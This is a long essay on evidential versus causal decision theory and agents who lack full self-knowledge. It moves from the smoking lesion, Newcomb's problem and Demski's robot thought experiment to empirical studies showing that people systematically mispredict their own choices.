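EDT and CDT disagree again if Nora is even slightly unsure that she has the urge. Suppose she is 95 percent sure. Smoking would raise this to about 99 percent, and not smoking would lower it to about 73 percent. Her credence in the lesion would then be 0.89 if she smoked and 0.68 if she didn't. The difference is more than 0.1, so under EDT she shouldn't smoke. She would have to be about 98 percent sure of her urge for EDT and CDT to agree.

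A defender of EDT could say that Nora's doubt is irrational, but Schwarz sees no good reason to think so. Ahmed, following Paul Horwich, suggests that people who don't know their own credences and utilities can't apply the rules of decision theory. Schwarz replies that they don't need to apply them. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, given its actual beliefs and desires. An agent could always do this while knowing nothing about either, much as a cyclist can keep her balance without knowing any physics. The axioms that Bolker and Jeffrey used to derive utilities from preferences don't require the agent to know its preferences either.

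Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defends the idealisation. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories as guides for agents, and a theory can't guide an agent who lacks access to the numbers that go into it. He adds that causal decision theory is demanding too, because an agent has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships.

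So the two philosophers disagree partly about what decision theory is for. If it is a guide for making choices, an agent that can't tell what it wants will have trouble following either theory. But if it is a standard for judging choices, we can ask which choice is best for Nora even if she couldn't work it out, and Lewis's objection stands.

### Thinking until the evidence runs out

Ahmed suggests that Nora may gain the self-knowledge she needs by deliberating, because as she decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and she can learn about her desire from that confidence. Schwarz objects that smoking remains bad news as long as she has any doubt that she will smoke. Once she has no doubt, not smoking has no defined expected utility, the same problem that faced the agent choosing between the $5 bill and the $10 bill.

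Brian Skyrms found a more precise version of this difficulty in Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Schwarz imagines an ordinary experimenter acting as the predictor. The experimenter offers someone a choice like this on two successive days, gives her a pill that stops her from remembering the first day's choice, and fills the second day's opaque box according to what she did on the first.

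Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the million is there if it takes one box and a 0.1 chance if it takes both. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has $101,000, so it should take one box. Under CDT, it should take both, because the million is already there or not and the second box adds $1,000 either way. The theories give different answers whenever the gap between the two probabilities is more than 0.001, because the gap is then worth more than $1,000 under EDT.

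Skyrms modelled deliberation as a series of small adjustments. He added Eells's idea to this model by assuming that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. At first the gap is 0.8, so taking one box looks much better and the agent becomes more confident that it will do so. This shrinks the gap, and at 0.001 the two options look equally good. If the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's credence that it will take one box, this happens when p is about 0.9997. If p went any higher, taking both boxes would look better and p would fall again. Skyrms described the agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", because it stays almost certain that it will take one box but never becomes fully certain.

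Huttegger argues that this agent stops deliberating too soon. Its choice would still give it evidence about the opaque box, so it may have more to learn about its own beliefs and desires. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking as long as the agent deliberates, even while the options look equally good. Once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and the agent ends up certain that it will take both, as it should under CDT. It may lean towards taking only one box for a while first.

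This works only if the gap shrinks far enough, and Huttegger doesn't claim that it always will. The agent may believe that the predictor knows something about the agent's decision-making that the agent could never discover by introspection. Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it endorses. An agent that suspects hidden influences doesn't think it is acting with integrity, and he considers this awkward for a follower of either theory. A CDT agent takes both boxes anyway, though perhaps for the wrong reasons.

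Huttegger has shown that evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory agree more often than Skyrms's model suggested. But this doesn't answer Lewis, who was asking about agents with incomplete self-knowledge. A follower of EDT who suspects hidden influences may still take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and Nora may still give up smoking without benefit.

### Robots that don't know what they like

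Demski (2017) raises a different objection in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, that the original example may be inconsistent. If everyone in it follows EDT and shares Nora's credences, nobody smokes, with or without the lesion. Smoking then can't be a sign of the lesion, so Nora has no reason to avoid it.

Schwarz describes a version that avoids this problem. People with the lesion want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both, so they smoke even if they follow EDT. Everyone else wants to smoke only slightly. Nora doesn't have the lesion, but she doesn't know that. Since she expects only people with the lesion to smoke, smoking has an expected utility of about 10 − 100 = −90 for her, and not smoking has about 0. Under EDT she doesn't smoke, though smoking would do her no harm. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. The case also requires Nora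 to be unsure whether she has an overwhelming desire to smoke, and we would expect her to notice a desire that strong.

Demski instead describes robots that act on their desires but can't notice them at all. One part of each robot holds its beliefs, and another part uses the robot's utilities to calculate what to do. The beliefs include nothing about the utilities, and the robot can't observe its own calculations.

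Half of the robots love smoking and assign it a utility of +10. The other half don't care for it and assign it −1, because of the expense. A hunter has a list of all the smoke-lovers and destroys them, whether or not they smoke. Every robot assigns a utility of −100 to being destroyed. The robots know all this, but no robot knows which type it is.

Under CDT, a smoke-lover's expected utility is 10 − 50 = −40 if it smokes and −50 if it doesn't, so it smokes. For a robot of the other type, expected utility is −51 if it smokes and −50 if it doesn't, so it doesn't smoke.

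Under EDT, a robot's choice depends on what the other robots do. Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random. If smoke-lovers smoked only by accident, as often as the other robots, smoking wouldn't be evidence of a robot's type. The expected utilities would be the same as under CDT, and the smoke-lovers would start smoking on purpose. But if they all smoked, a robot that smoked would almost certainly be on the hunter's list, and one that didn't would almost certainly be safe. Smoking would then have an expected utility of about −90 and not smoking about 0, so they would stop.

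They settle at the point where smoking and not smoking look equally good to a smoke-lover. At this point hardly any robots smoke, so a robot that doesn't smoke still has about a 1/2 chance of being on the list, and not smoking has an expected utility of −50. If p is the chance that a robot is on the list given that it smokes, then

10 − 100p = −50, so p = 0.6.

The two types of robot are equally common, so smoke-lovers must smoke 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as often as the others. If the others smoke by accident 1 percent of the time, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 percent of the time.

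A commenter on Demski's post worked out the results for other proportions of smoke-lovers. If n, the fraction of robots that are smoke-lovers, is less than 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times as often as the other robots, or 1.5 times as often when n is 0.5. If n is more than 0.9, a robot already expects to be on the list, so it has little to lose by finding out. Smoke-lovers then smoke 10 − 9/n of the time, or about 53 percent when n is 0.95.

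With equal numbers, then, smoke-lovers that follow EDT almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway. An agent can sometimes avoid such mistakes by choosing a policy before it learns about its situation, but this doesn't help the robots, because they already know nothing about their own type. Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent, but he thinks it is a plausible extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

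### A case that goes the other way

Another commenter changed the utilities so that CDT does worse. In this version, no robot minds being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover +10 but later makes it terribly ill, which has a utility of −100, unless the hunter destroys it first. Smoking has a utility of −100 for the other robots, and not smoking has a utility of 0 for everyone. Since the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, each would gain 10 by smoking.

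Under CDT, a smoke-lover thinks it has an even chance of being on the list. Smoking therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it doesn't smoke. Under EDT, it reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list. Smoking then has an expected utility of about 10, so it smokes.

But EDT doesn't guarantee this result. If smoke-lovers had so far smoked only by accident, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type. The expected utility of smoking would then be −40 under EDT as well, so smoke-lovers would never choose to smoke.

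The commenter traces both examples to an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. When a smoke-lover considers the possibility that it belongs to the other type, it wrongly keeps using a smoke-lover's utilities. The −90 is what smoking would be worth to a smoke-lover that isn't on the list, but there are no such robots. A robot that isn't on the list doesn't love smoking, and smoking is worth −100 to it.

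A consistent robot would use each type's utilities for the case where it is that type. In Demski's original example, smoking raises a smoke-lover's utility by 10 and lowers the other type's by 1, so a robot that doesn't know its type expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 by smoking. Both types get this answer, so all the robots smoke, smoking is no evidence of a robot's type, and EDT and CDT lead to the same choice. But half of the robots now smoke although they would rather not, because no robot acts on its own wants.

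A third commenter defended CDT with a story that has much the same structure. A magic sword leads good people to do heroic deeds but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. A woman who doesn't know whether she is good or evil must decide whether to take it. By her own values, taking the sword is worth +10 if she is good and −90 if she is evil, and leaving it is worth 0. If she thinks the two equally likely, leaving it seems sensible and is what she should do under CDT. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword and conclude that she is good, but then she would have evidence that the robots lack.

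This fairly describes the information the woman has. But only a good person would value heroic deeds at +10, so the utilities in her calculation already show that she is good. She doesn't know this, but her choice could still depend on it if she followed a different rule.

### States we can't always recognise

Demski's robots are an extreme case, but the philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that nobody can know their own mind completely. A state is luminous if anyone who is in it can know that they are. Feeling cold seems luminous, since it is hard to see how someone could feel cold and be unable to tell.

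Williamson argues against this roughly as follows. A man feels cold at dawn and warm at noon, and he warms up so slowly that he can't notice any change from one second to the next. Suppose that at some moment he knows he feels cold. A second later he is almost as confident that he does. If he no longer felt cold by then, he would be confidently wrong in a situation he could hardly tell apart from the earlier one, and his earlier confidence would have been too unreliable to count as knowledge. So he must still feel cold. If feeling cold were luminous, he could know this too, and repeating the argument for every second would show that he still feels cold at noon, when he actually feels warm. So at some moment he must feel cold but be unable to know it.

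The same argument applies to wanting coffee more than tea, if the preference fades gradually over the morning. Selim Berker objects that feeling cold may be partly a matter of believing that one feels cold, at least for someone who has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold. Isaacs and Levinstein reply in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (2024) that the objection doesn't cover snap judgments. They also point out that nobody can reliably feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358.

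Isaacs and Levinstein show how an agent can lose money by not knowing its own wants. Jane has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if it stays dry and costs her $1 if it rains. She takes it, it rains, and she loses $1. Her loss is just bad luck, since the weather could have been different while everything about Jane stayed the same.

But Jane is also unsure of her own credence in rain, and thinks there is only a 1/2 chance that it is 1/2. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain is *not* 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is. Its expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so under the usual rule she should take it. But her credence is 1/2, so she would lose $1 whatever the weather.

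### Acting on what one doesn't know about oneself

Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a rational agent never chooses an option that is bound to turn out worse than another, given the agent's actual credences, utilities and available acts. To satisfy this principle, they have the agent calculate with its credences *given* the facts about its own credences, utilities and available acts, instead of its ordinary credences. They call such a rule self-confident, and both EDT and CDT have self-confident versions.

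Given that Jane's credence in rain is 1/2, the probability that her credence is 1/2 is 1. So under a self-confident rule, she should refuse any bet against her credence being 1/2, whatever the odds. The rule doesn't change her bets about the weather itself, as long as she thinks the weather is unrelated to her state of mind.

An agent can follow a rule that depends on facts it doesn't know. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a robot, Hal, whose builder can't make it certain of its own credences and utilities. The builder can still program Hal to choose by a self-confident rule, because the program can use Hal's credences and utilities even if Hal isn't certain what they are.

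Such a rule would work well for Demski's robots. A robot with a smoke-lover's utilities is certain to be on the hunter's list, so smoking has a utility of −90 and not smoking −100, and it smokes. In the reversed example the utilities are 10 and 0, so it smokes again. A good person would take the sword. Self-confident EDT and self-confident CDT give the same results. In effect, the rule gives an agent the benefit of the tickle defence without requiring it to notice the tickle.

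The rule can also change what an agent should do under CDT. In an example from Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose he gives a world without psychopaths a utility of 10 and his own death −100, and his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05. Under ordinary CDT, pressing has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so he should press. But suppose the probability that he is a psychopath, given that he has these utilities, is 0.9. Under self-confident CDT, pressing has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, so he shouldn't.

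Even without knowing what he wants, Paul can work out that he shouldn't press. If he would rather let the psychopaths live, he shouldn't press. If he would rather kill them, he is probably one of them, so he still shouldn't press. But under ordinary CDT, he can't tell what to do unless he knows which he would prefer. Self-confident rules are therefore sometimes easier to follow than ordinary ones.

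### Why an agent might prefer the new rule

Jane herself should expect to do better under a self-confident rule. If she takes the bet about her credence, she expects to gain $0.50. Under the self-confident rule, she would take the bet only if she was going to win it. She thinks there is a 1/2 chance of that, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $2 = $1.

This is an instance of a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. It is usually taken to show that an agent never expects to lose by learning something for free. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the agent doesn't have to learn anything, as long as its choices depend on the true answer.

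Good's theorem assumes that the agent's acts are independent of the facts in question, which isn't true in Newcomb's problem. When this assumption fails, an agent that follows EDT may pay to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein respond that credences based on more true information are more accurate in expectation, so any theory that favours less accurate credences must be irrational. This argument is the weakest part of their case, since someone who accepts EDT has already accepted that an agent can have reason to avoid bad news.

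They also show that an agent that doesn't know its own credences can lose money in every possible situation. Suppose Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks each equally likely. She can buy either or both of two bets for 25 cents each. The first pays $1 if it rains and her credence in rain is 0.4. The second pays $1 if it doesn't rain and her credence in rain is 0.6.

If her credence is 0.6, she thinks the first bet has a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of winning and the second a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance. So she buys the first, which can win only if her credence is 0.4. If her credence is 0.4, she buys the second, which can win only if it is 0.6. She loses 25 cents in either case, whatever the weather. Under a self-confident rule, she would buy the other bet in each case and have a 0.4 chance of winning $1.

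### Sleepwalkers who win their bets

A self-confident agent may have no idea why she acts as she does. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that such an agent would stake her life against a nickel that her credences and utilities are exactly what they are. She would win, but she would probably expect to die and think some madness had made her accept. This conflicts with the idea that decision theory should guide us. Frank Jackson argued that a guide to action must in some sense be present to the agent's mind, and the facts behind this bet are not present to hers.

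Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary decision theory has the same defect. Under the usual rule, someone who thinks it will rain, but has no idea how confident she is, should accept an even bet on rain. But she can't tell that she should, because the answer depends on a credence she doesn't know. The same problem arises when an agent doesn't know what he is able to do. John sees $100 on the pavement and bends down to pick it up, but his back gives out and he spends three days in hospital. Picking up the money was never one of his options. Ordinary decision theory ranks only the acts that are available, so what John should have done under it depended on a fact he didn't know.

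They conclude that anyone who doesn't fully know her own mind is a kind of sleepwalker, and might as well be a sleepwalker who takes winning bets. This reply shows that ordinary theories can't always guide us, but they may still do so more often. Few people are very unsure whether they expect rain, and most would want an explanation before betting their lives to win a nickel.

One could also ask why, if an agent can act as though it were certain of its own credences, it shouldn't act as though it were certain of its height, or of everything. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that any decision theory already uses credences, utilities and available acts to choose an act, so a self-confident rule needs no further information. They accept that if we could build an agent whose choices were sensitive to its height, it might be good to make it act as though it knew its height too.

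Self-confident rules are harder to combine with the view that an agent's choices define its credences and utilities. Jane won't bet at any odds against her credence being 1/2, so anyone who defines credences by bets will say she is certain that it is 1/2. On that view, an agent can't follow a self-confident rule while being unsure of its own credences or utilities. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the standard theorems assume the ordinary rule, so we can't use them to reject a new one. They prove a theorem for self-confident EDT, but it starts not only from the agent's preferences but also from its judgments about what is more likely. If choices reveal an agent's state of mind but don't define it, there is no puzzle, because Jane has doubts about her credence that her bets don't show.

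If Jane's choices depend on her credences, however, she may be able to infer her credences from her choices. Zollman and Dorst (2024) argue in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* that this makes it hard for an agent that reliably acts on its credences to stay ignorant of them. Suppose Jane knows that she would buy the first of the 25-cent bets only if her credence in rain were 0.6. After buying it, she can infer that her credence is 0.6 and that she has wasted her money, but she won't make that mistake again.

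For her ignorance to last, the connection between her credences and her acts must be unreliable too, or at least she must think it is. Zollman and Dorst cite a suggestion by some researchers in cognitive science that people act on random samples drawn from their credences rather than directly on the credences. Jane might then buy the bet on one occasion and refuse it on another without changing her mind about the rain, so she could learn little about her beliefs from a single purchase.

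## How well do people predict what they would do?

Jane didn't know her own credence in rain, but she could learn about it afterwards from the bets she bought. An agent that uses the hypothetical-choice model to find out what it wants, however, has to know what it would do before it does it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people know this, usually by asking them what they would do in some situation and then observing what they, or others like them, do in it.

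### Generous acts

In 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published experiments on students at Cornell University. Most people think they are kinder than average, and Epley told ScienceBlog (2001) that he and Dunning wanted to know whether people think too little of others or too much of themselves. In one experiment, they asked students (251 of them, according to the journalist Benedict Carey) whether they would buy a daffodil at a campus sale for a cancer charity.

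*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes this experiment and several like it. The students predicted what they would do and what other students would do, and the researchers then checked what students did.

| Act | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
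| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help pick up a spilled jigsaw when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick up a spilled jigsaw in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In the voting study, students made the predictions for others after reading a few facts about the person, such as how interested she was in the election.

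Some of these gaps may have arisen even though people judged their own chances correctly. Someone who thinks there is a 65 percent chance that she will vote will probably say yes if asked whether she will. If 100 people like her all say yes and 65 of them vote, their estimates were accurate. This could explain the results for voting and for the prisoner's dilemma. It is barely consistent with the daffodil result. If 83 in every 100 students thought they were more likely than not to buy a daffodil, we should expect at least 41 or 42 to buy one, and 43 did. It can't explain the jigsaw result, because those students estimated their chance of helping at about 90 percent, and when people were in a group, fewer than a quarter helped.

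People are less likely to help when others are present, partly because everyone waits to see what everyone else will do. The students in the jigsaw study expected the presence of a group to lower other people's rate of helping by 22 percentage points, which is close to the real drop of 27, but they thought it would make no difference to their own.

Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". We consider other people's circumstances when we predict what they will do, but we mostly consult our intentions when we predict what we will do. This can make people turn down help. In another study he describes, people thought that a service that offered savings tips and monitored their finances would have almost no effect on whether they kept to a budget. But people randomly assigned to the service were about 11 percent more likely to reach their goals.

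If Dunning is right, many people who try to predict what they will choose are instead reporting what they have decided, like a smoker who says on Monday that she will refuse a cigarette on Friday.

### Harassment and racism

The largest gap between what people predict and what they do comes from a study of sexual harassment. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women, average age 19, to imagine a man interviewing them for a job as a research assistant and asking whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether they think it is important for women to wear bras to work. The researchers told the women to write down how they would react, not how they should. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions, and 28 percent said they would walk out or confront him rudely.

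Woodzicka and LaFrance then advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women who applied. The women didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. Half of them, chosen at random, were asked the three harassing questions, mixed in with ordinary ones. All 25 answered every question, and none walked out or reported the interviewer. About a third politely asked him why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end of the interview.

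A sample of 25 people is small, but large enough to show that the predictions were wrong. If even 12 percent of women would refuse to answer, a group of 25 would have only about a 4 percent chance of including none who refused. A more serious limitation is that the women who made the predictions weren't the ones who went to the interview. The applicants were slightly older, and they had all answered an advertisement for the job.

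The applicants' feelings also differed from what the other women had predicted. Among the women who imagined the interview, 27 percent expected to be angry and 2 percent expected to be afraid. Among those who went through it, 16 percent said they were angry and 40 percent reported some fear. The more afraid an applicant was, the less likely she was to confront the interviewer, while her anger made no detectable difference.

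The women who imagined the interview may still have been right about what they wanted. They had no job to lose, whereas an applicant who refused to answer would be risking the job in front of a man who had just frightened her. The imagined refusal left out most of what made the real one hard, so the two groups were arguably choosing between different options. But this doesn't much help someone who tries to learn what she wants by imagining choices, because she can't tell what she has left out.

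In 2009, Kerry Kawakami and her colleagues published an experiment in which participants had much less to lose by acting. A white man made a racist comment about a black man. Some participants were in the room and later chose one of the two men as a partner. Others read about the incident or watched it, and predicted whom they would choose. According to National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism*, about 10 to 20 percent of the people making predictions thought they would choose the white man, but 63 percent of those who had been in the room chose him. Choosing a partner didn't require confronting anyone, so fear of a confrontation can't easily explain the difference. Kawakami told York University that people expect a racist act to upset them very much, but respond much less strongly when they witness one.

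Researchers disagree about why. In the Yale Daily News, John Dovidio, who worked on the study, suggested that people have unconscious biases, so a racist comment seems less wrong to them than they expect. Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie suggested, more charitably, that people's emotions depend on the role they see themselves in. Those who read about or watched the incident thought of themselves as egalitarians, while someone in the room may have been thinking of herself as a student in an experiment. On either explanation, people mispredicted their choice because they mispredicted how they would feel. In *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) review the later research and conclude that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

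### What people say they would pay

Economists sometimes need to know how much people value things that nobody sells, such as a clean lake, so they ask people how much they would pay. They have tested this method by comparing answers given when the payment is imaginary with answers given when it is real. The difference is called hypothetical bias.

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined the results of 29 experiments and found that people overstated how much they valued things by a factor of about three on average. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi cite another review, of 35 results, in which the ratio of hypothetical to real values ranges from 0.75 to 26, so in at least one case people said they would pay less than they really did. Averages can mislead when the range is this wide. If three experiments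 find a ratio of 1.2 and a fourth finds 26, the average is 7.4, though three of the four groups were nearly right.

The bias seems much smaller for consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, estimate it at 21 percent on average and find that it is larger for expensive products and specialty goods.

The bias can make the hypothetical-choice model rank a person's wants wrongly if it is larger for some goods than for others. Suppose someone would really pay $12 for a lamp and $10 to protect a lake. If she overstates the lamp by 21 percent and the lake by a factor of three, she will tell us about $14.50 and $30, and we will wrongly conclude that she wants to protect the lake more than she wants the lamp. If she overstated every price by 21 percent, the bias would do little harm to the model, because the goods would stay in the right order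 and the gaps between them would stay in proportion.

She may not be wrong about herself, though. She doesn't actually have to pay, so she may name a high figure to show that she approves of protecting lakes. Savage preferred to ask people what they would do because he distrusted opinions expressed only in words, but people can also answer that question without doing anything.

### Going to the gym

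The predictions so far were mostly about unfamiliar situations. People also mispredict things they do every week, and economists have a simple model of how this can happen.

Suppose that the effort of going to the gym lowers Ruth's utility by 6 units, and the better health that comes later raises it by 10. On Monday, she considers whether she will go on Friday. The gain exceeds the loss by 10 − 6 = 4, so she predicts that she will. On Friday, the effort is immediate but the benefit is still in the future, and Ruth gives anything in the future only half its usual weight. Going is now worth 5 − 6 = −1, so she stays at home.

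Economists call this present bias. They use β (beta) for the weight a person gives to everything in the future, so Ruth's β is 0.5. Her bias doesn't change her decision on Monday, because the drawback and the benefit of going are both still in the future. Halving both gives 5 − 3 = 2, which still favours going.

Ruth is naive in the sense that she doesn't expect to be biased on Friday, so she sees no need to commit herself to going. A sophisticated person has the same bias but knows about it, so she correctly predicts that she will stay at home. She may then try to change the outcome, for example by promising on Monday to pay a friend if she doesn't go. If the payment would cost her 2 units, then on Friday going would be worth −1 and staying at home −2, so she would go.

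DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, looked for mistakes in how people predict their own behavior, using the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, people could pay a monthly fee or buy a $100 pass for ten visits. Among 866 people who chose a monthly membership without an employer subsidy, the average monthly fee over the first six months was about $75, so they needed to go seven or eight times a month to match the price of the passes. They went 4.4 times a month on average and paid about $17 a visit. Eighty percent would have saved money with the passes, and the average member lost about $600 over the whole membership.

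The records don't include the members' own predictions, so DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a shopping mall in California and asked the gym-goers among them how often they expected to go in the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, while the members in New England averaged 4.2. When asked to suppose that they expected to go about five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the passes. This suggests that many people choose the monthly fee because they expect to go more often than they will, though the survey was small and none of those interviewed came from the original clubs.

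There are other explanations for the high cost per visit. Some people may dislike paying each time, or may have been persuaded by a salesman. Sophisticated members might choose the monthly fee because paying $10 at the door would give them another reason to stay at home. But sophistication can't explain why people in the mall predicted twice as many visits as gym members typically make. It also doesn't explain why monthly members let more than two full months pass, on average, between their last visit and the end of their membership. This delay cost them $187, though cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. Naive members may delay because they keep planning to cancel next week.

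DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, but they don't claim to know exactly what people are overconfident about. Members may overestimate their self-control, as Ruth does, or wrongly expect exercise to become easier to fit into their lives. DellaVigna and Malmendier also concede that pressure from the clubs' staff could explain most of the findings.

Inferring people's wants from their choices can therefore mislead. The monthly members chose their contract because they had a false belief about how often they would go to the gym. An economist who saw only the contracts would wrongly conclude that they go at least twice a week.

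### Which choice shows what Ruth wants?

On Monday, Ruth tries to find out whether she wants to go to the gym on Friday more than she wants to stay at home. She predicts that she will go, and concludes that she wants to go more. On Friday she stays at home, and anyone watching her would conclude the opposite.

Ruth's answer on Monday matches what she would choose that day, so it isn't enough for a defender of the model to reply that her prediction was wrong. If the gym offered her a place on Monday in a Friday class that she couldn't get out of, she would accept, because on Monday she rates going 2 higher than staying at home. If she had to choose on Friday, she would stay at home. Both choices are facts about what she would do, and the model has no rule for which day's choice counts.

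Better self-knowledge wouldn't solve this problem. A sophisticated person makes no false predictions, so she knows that she would book the class on Monday and skip an optional one on Friday, but she can still wonder which choice shows what she wants. We could say that she wants different things on different days, as a supporter of the defining version would say about the smoker, but then we can't use her choices to settle whether she should book the class.

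### Work now or work later

We don't know what any of the gym members predicted, so we can't tell from the records whether the same person changes her mind. To study this directly, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, offered 100 people various wages over seven weeks for transcribing text, which was meant to be unpleasant. The participants chose how many tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates, and predicted how many they would choose when the time came.

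Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they had to do them immediately, so someone who would agree to 50 tasks for next week would agree to only 44 or 45 for today. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that β is 0.83 on average. Participants mostly failed to anticipate this drop in the number of tasks they would choose. In one version of the paper, the individual estimates imply that they understood only 9 to 18 percent of their bias, so a typical participant expected to behave almost as if she had none.

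A β of 0.83 is a much milder bias than Ruth's. If hers were 0.83, going to the gym on Friday would be worth 0.83 × 10 − 6 = 2.3, so she would go, as she predicted. She would stay at home only if the later benefit were less than 6/0.83, or about 7.2, so she would mispredict her choice when the benefit was between 6 and 7.2. With a β of 0.5, she would mispredict it whenever the benefit was between 6 and 12. An average participant's predictions should therefore be wrong only when the decision is fairly close. But these mistakes can add up, because someone who puts off cancelling a membership by one more day can make the same small mistake for months.

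Augenblick and Rabin also found evidence of projection bias, the tendency to assume that we will feel in the future much as we feel now. A tired person may turn down work for next week, although she will have rested by then. She underestimates what she would be willing to do, so people's errors about themselves don't always flatter them.

Reddinger (2025) suggests that present bias may partly reflect a preference for certainty. Anything in the future might fail to happen, so someone who prefers certain outcomes will also tend to prefer immediate ones. To separate the two preferences, Reddinger had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the work began and once when it was imminent. Their choices changed more when the consequences were certain. The experiment compares earlier and later choices, not predictions, so it doesn't show whether the workers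 expected their choices to change. But it does suggest that questions about hypothetical choices need to specify how certain the outcomes are and when they will happen.

### What the experiments can show

Laboratory experiments and field studies have different weaknesses. In a laboratory, researchers can fix the options and the wages, and ask the same people to predict and then to choose, without a salesman influencing them. They can then measure how far a person's choices depart from her predictions, and whether the delay between the two is responsible. But transcribing text for a few dollars isn't much like choosing a career, and people may behave better or worse when they know a researcher is watching.

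The gym members were spending their own money and didn't know economists would study them, so real people almost certainly make costly mistakes of this kind. It is harder to tell why. Woodzicka and LaFrance combined the two approaches by staging a realistic interview and randomly choosing who would face the harassing questions. This design supports their conclusion that the questions made women afraid, but because they compared one group's predictions with another group's actions, we can't tell which women would have acted as they predicted.

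### Random errors and systematic errors

A person can often mispredict her choices and still use the model, if her mistakes are random. Suppose we are measuring how much she wants tea, on the scale where water is 0 and coffee is 1. She would be indifferent between tea and a 0.7 chance of coffee, but when she imagines the choice, her answers vary between 0.6 and 0.8. If she is as likely to guess too high as too low, the average of several answers will be close to 0.7, and her mistakes will matter only when her options are nearly equal.

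Systematic errors don't average out. Suppose she thinks she is bolder than she is, and says 0.7 when she would insist on a 0.9 chance of coffee before giving up the tea. We will get about 0.7 however often we ask. The errors in the experiments on generosity, harassment and present bias were all systematic, since most people were wrong in the same direction.

The errors in these experiments depend on the situation, so we can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount, as we could with a bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too much. In Dunning's examples, the gap between prediction and behaviour runs from 23 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma to about 67 for helping in a group. To correct people's predictions, we would need to know how far they overestimate themselves in each kind of situation.

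Dunning recommends asking what other people would do instead, or letting someone who knows us make the prediction. Roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last better than the student does. The advice is sensible, but predictions about others go wrong too. In all of Dunning's own examples, the students overestimated other people, though usually by less than they overestimated themselves. Woodzicka and LaFrance also point out that the people Stanley Milgram asked predicted that most others would refuse an order to inflict harm, when in fact most obeyed. Even when the advice works, it changes the model, because someone who learns what she would do from statistics about other students isn't relying on any special knowledge of herself.

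### When people predict well

People know something about what they will do. In one of the voting studies that Dunning describes, the correlation between students' predictions and whether they voted was 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Students who said they would vote were considerably more likely to do so than those who said they wouldn't, even though too many said yes. But other students who had seen only five pieces of information about a person predicted her behaviour almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48, so the accuracy of self-predictions is hardly evidence of privileged access.

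Although the gym members overestimated how often they would go, they could roughly tell whether they were more likely to go than other members. Those who signed up for a year went about 10 percent more often in their second, third and fourth months than those who paid monthly, as we would expect if the keenest people chose the longer commitment.

Some groups predict their generosity accurately too. Dunning and his colleagues asked children at a summer school on Mallorca how many sweets they would donate to other children, and a week later asked them to donate some. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted. Children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave on average as many as they had predicted. Some of them may have predicted too many and others too few, but such random errors do little harm to the model.

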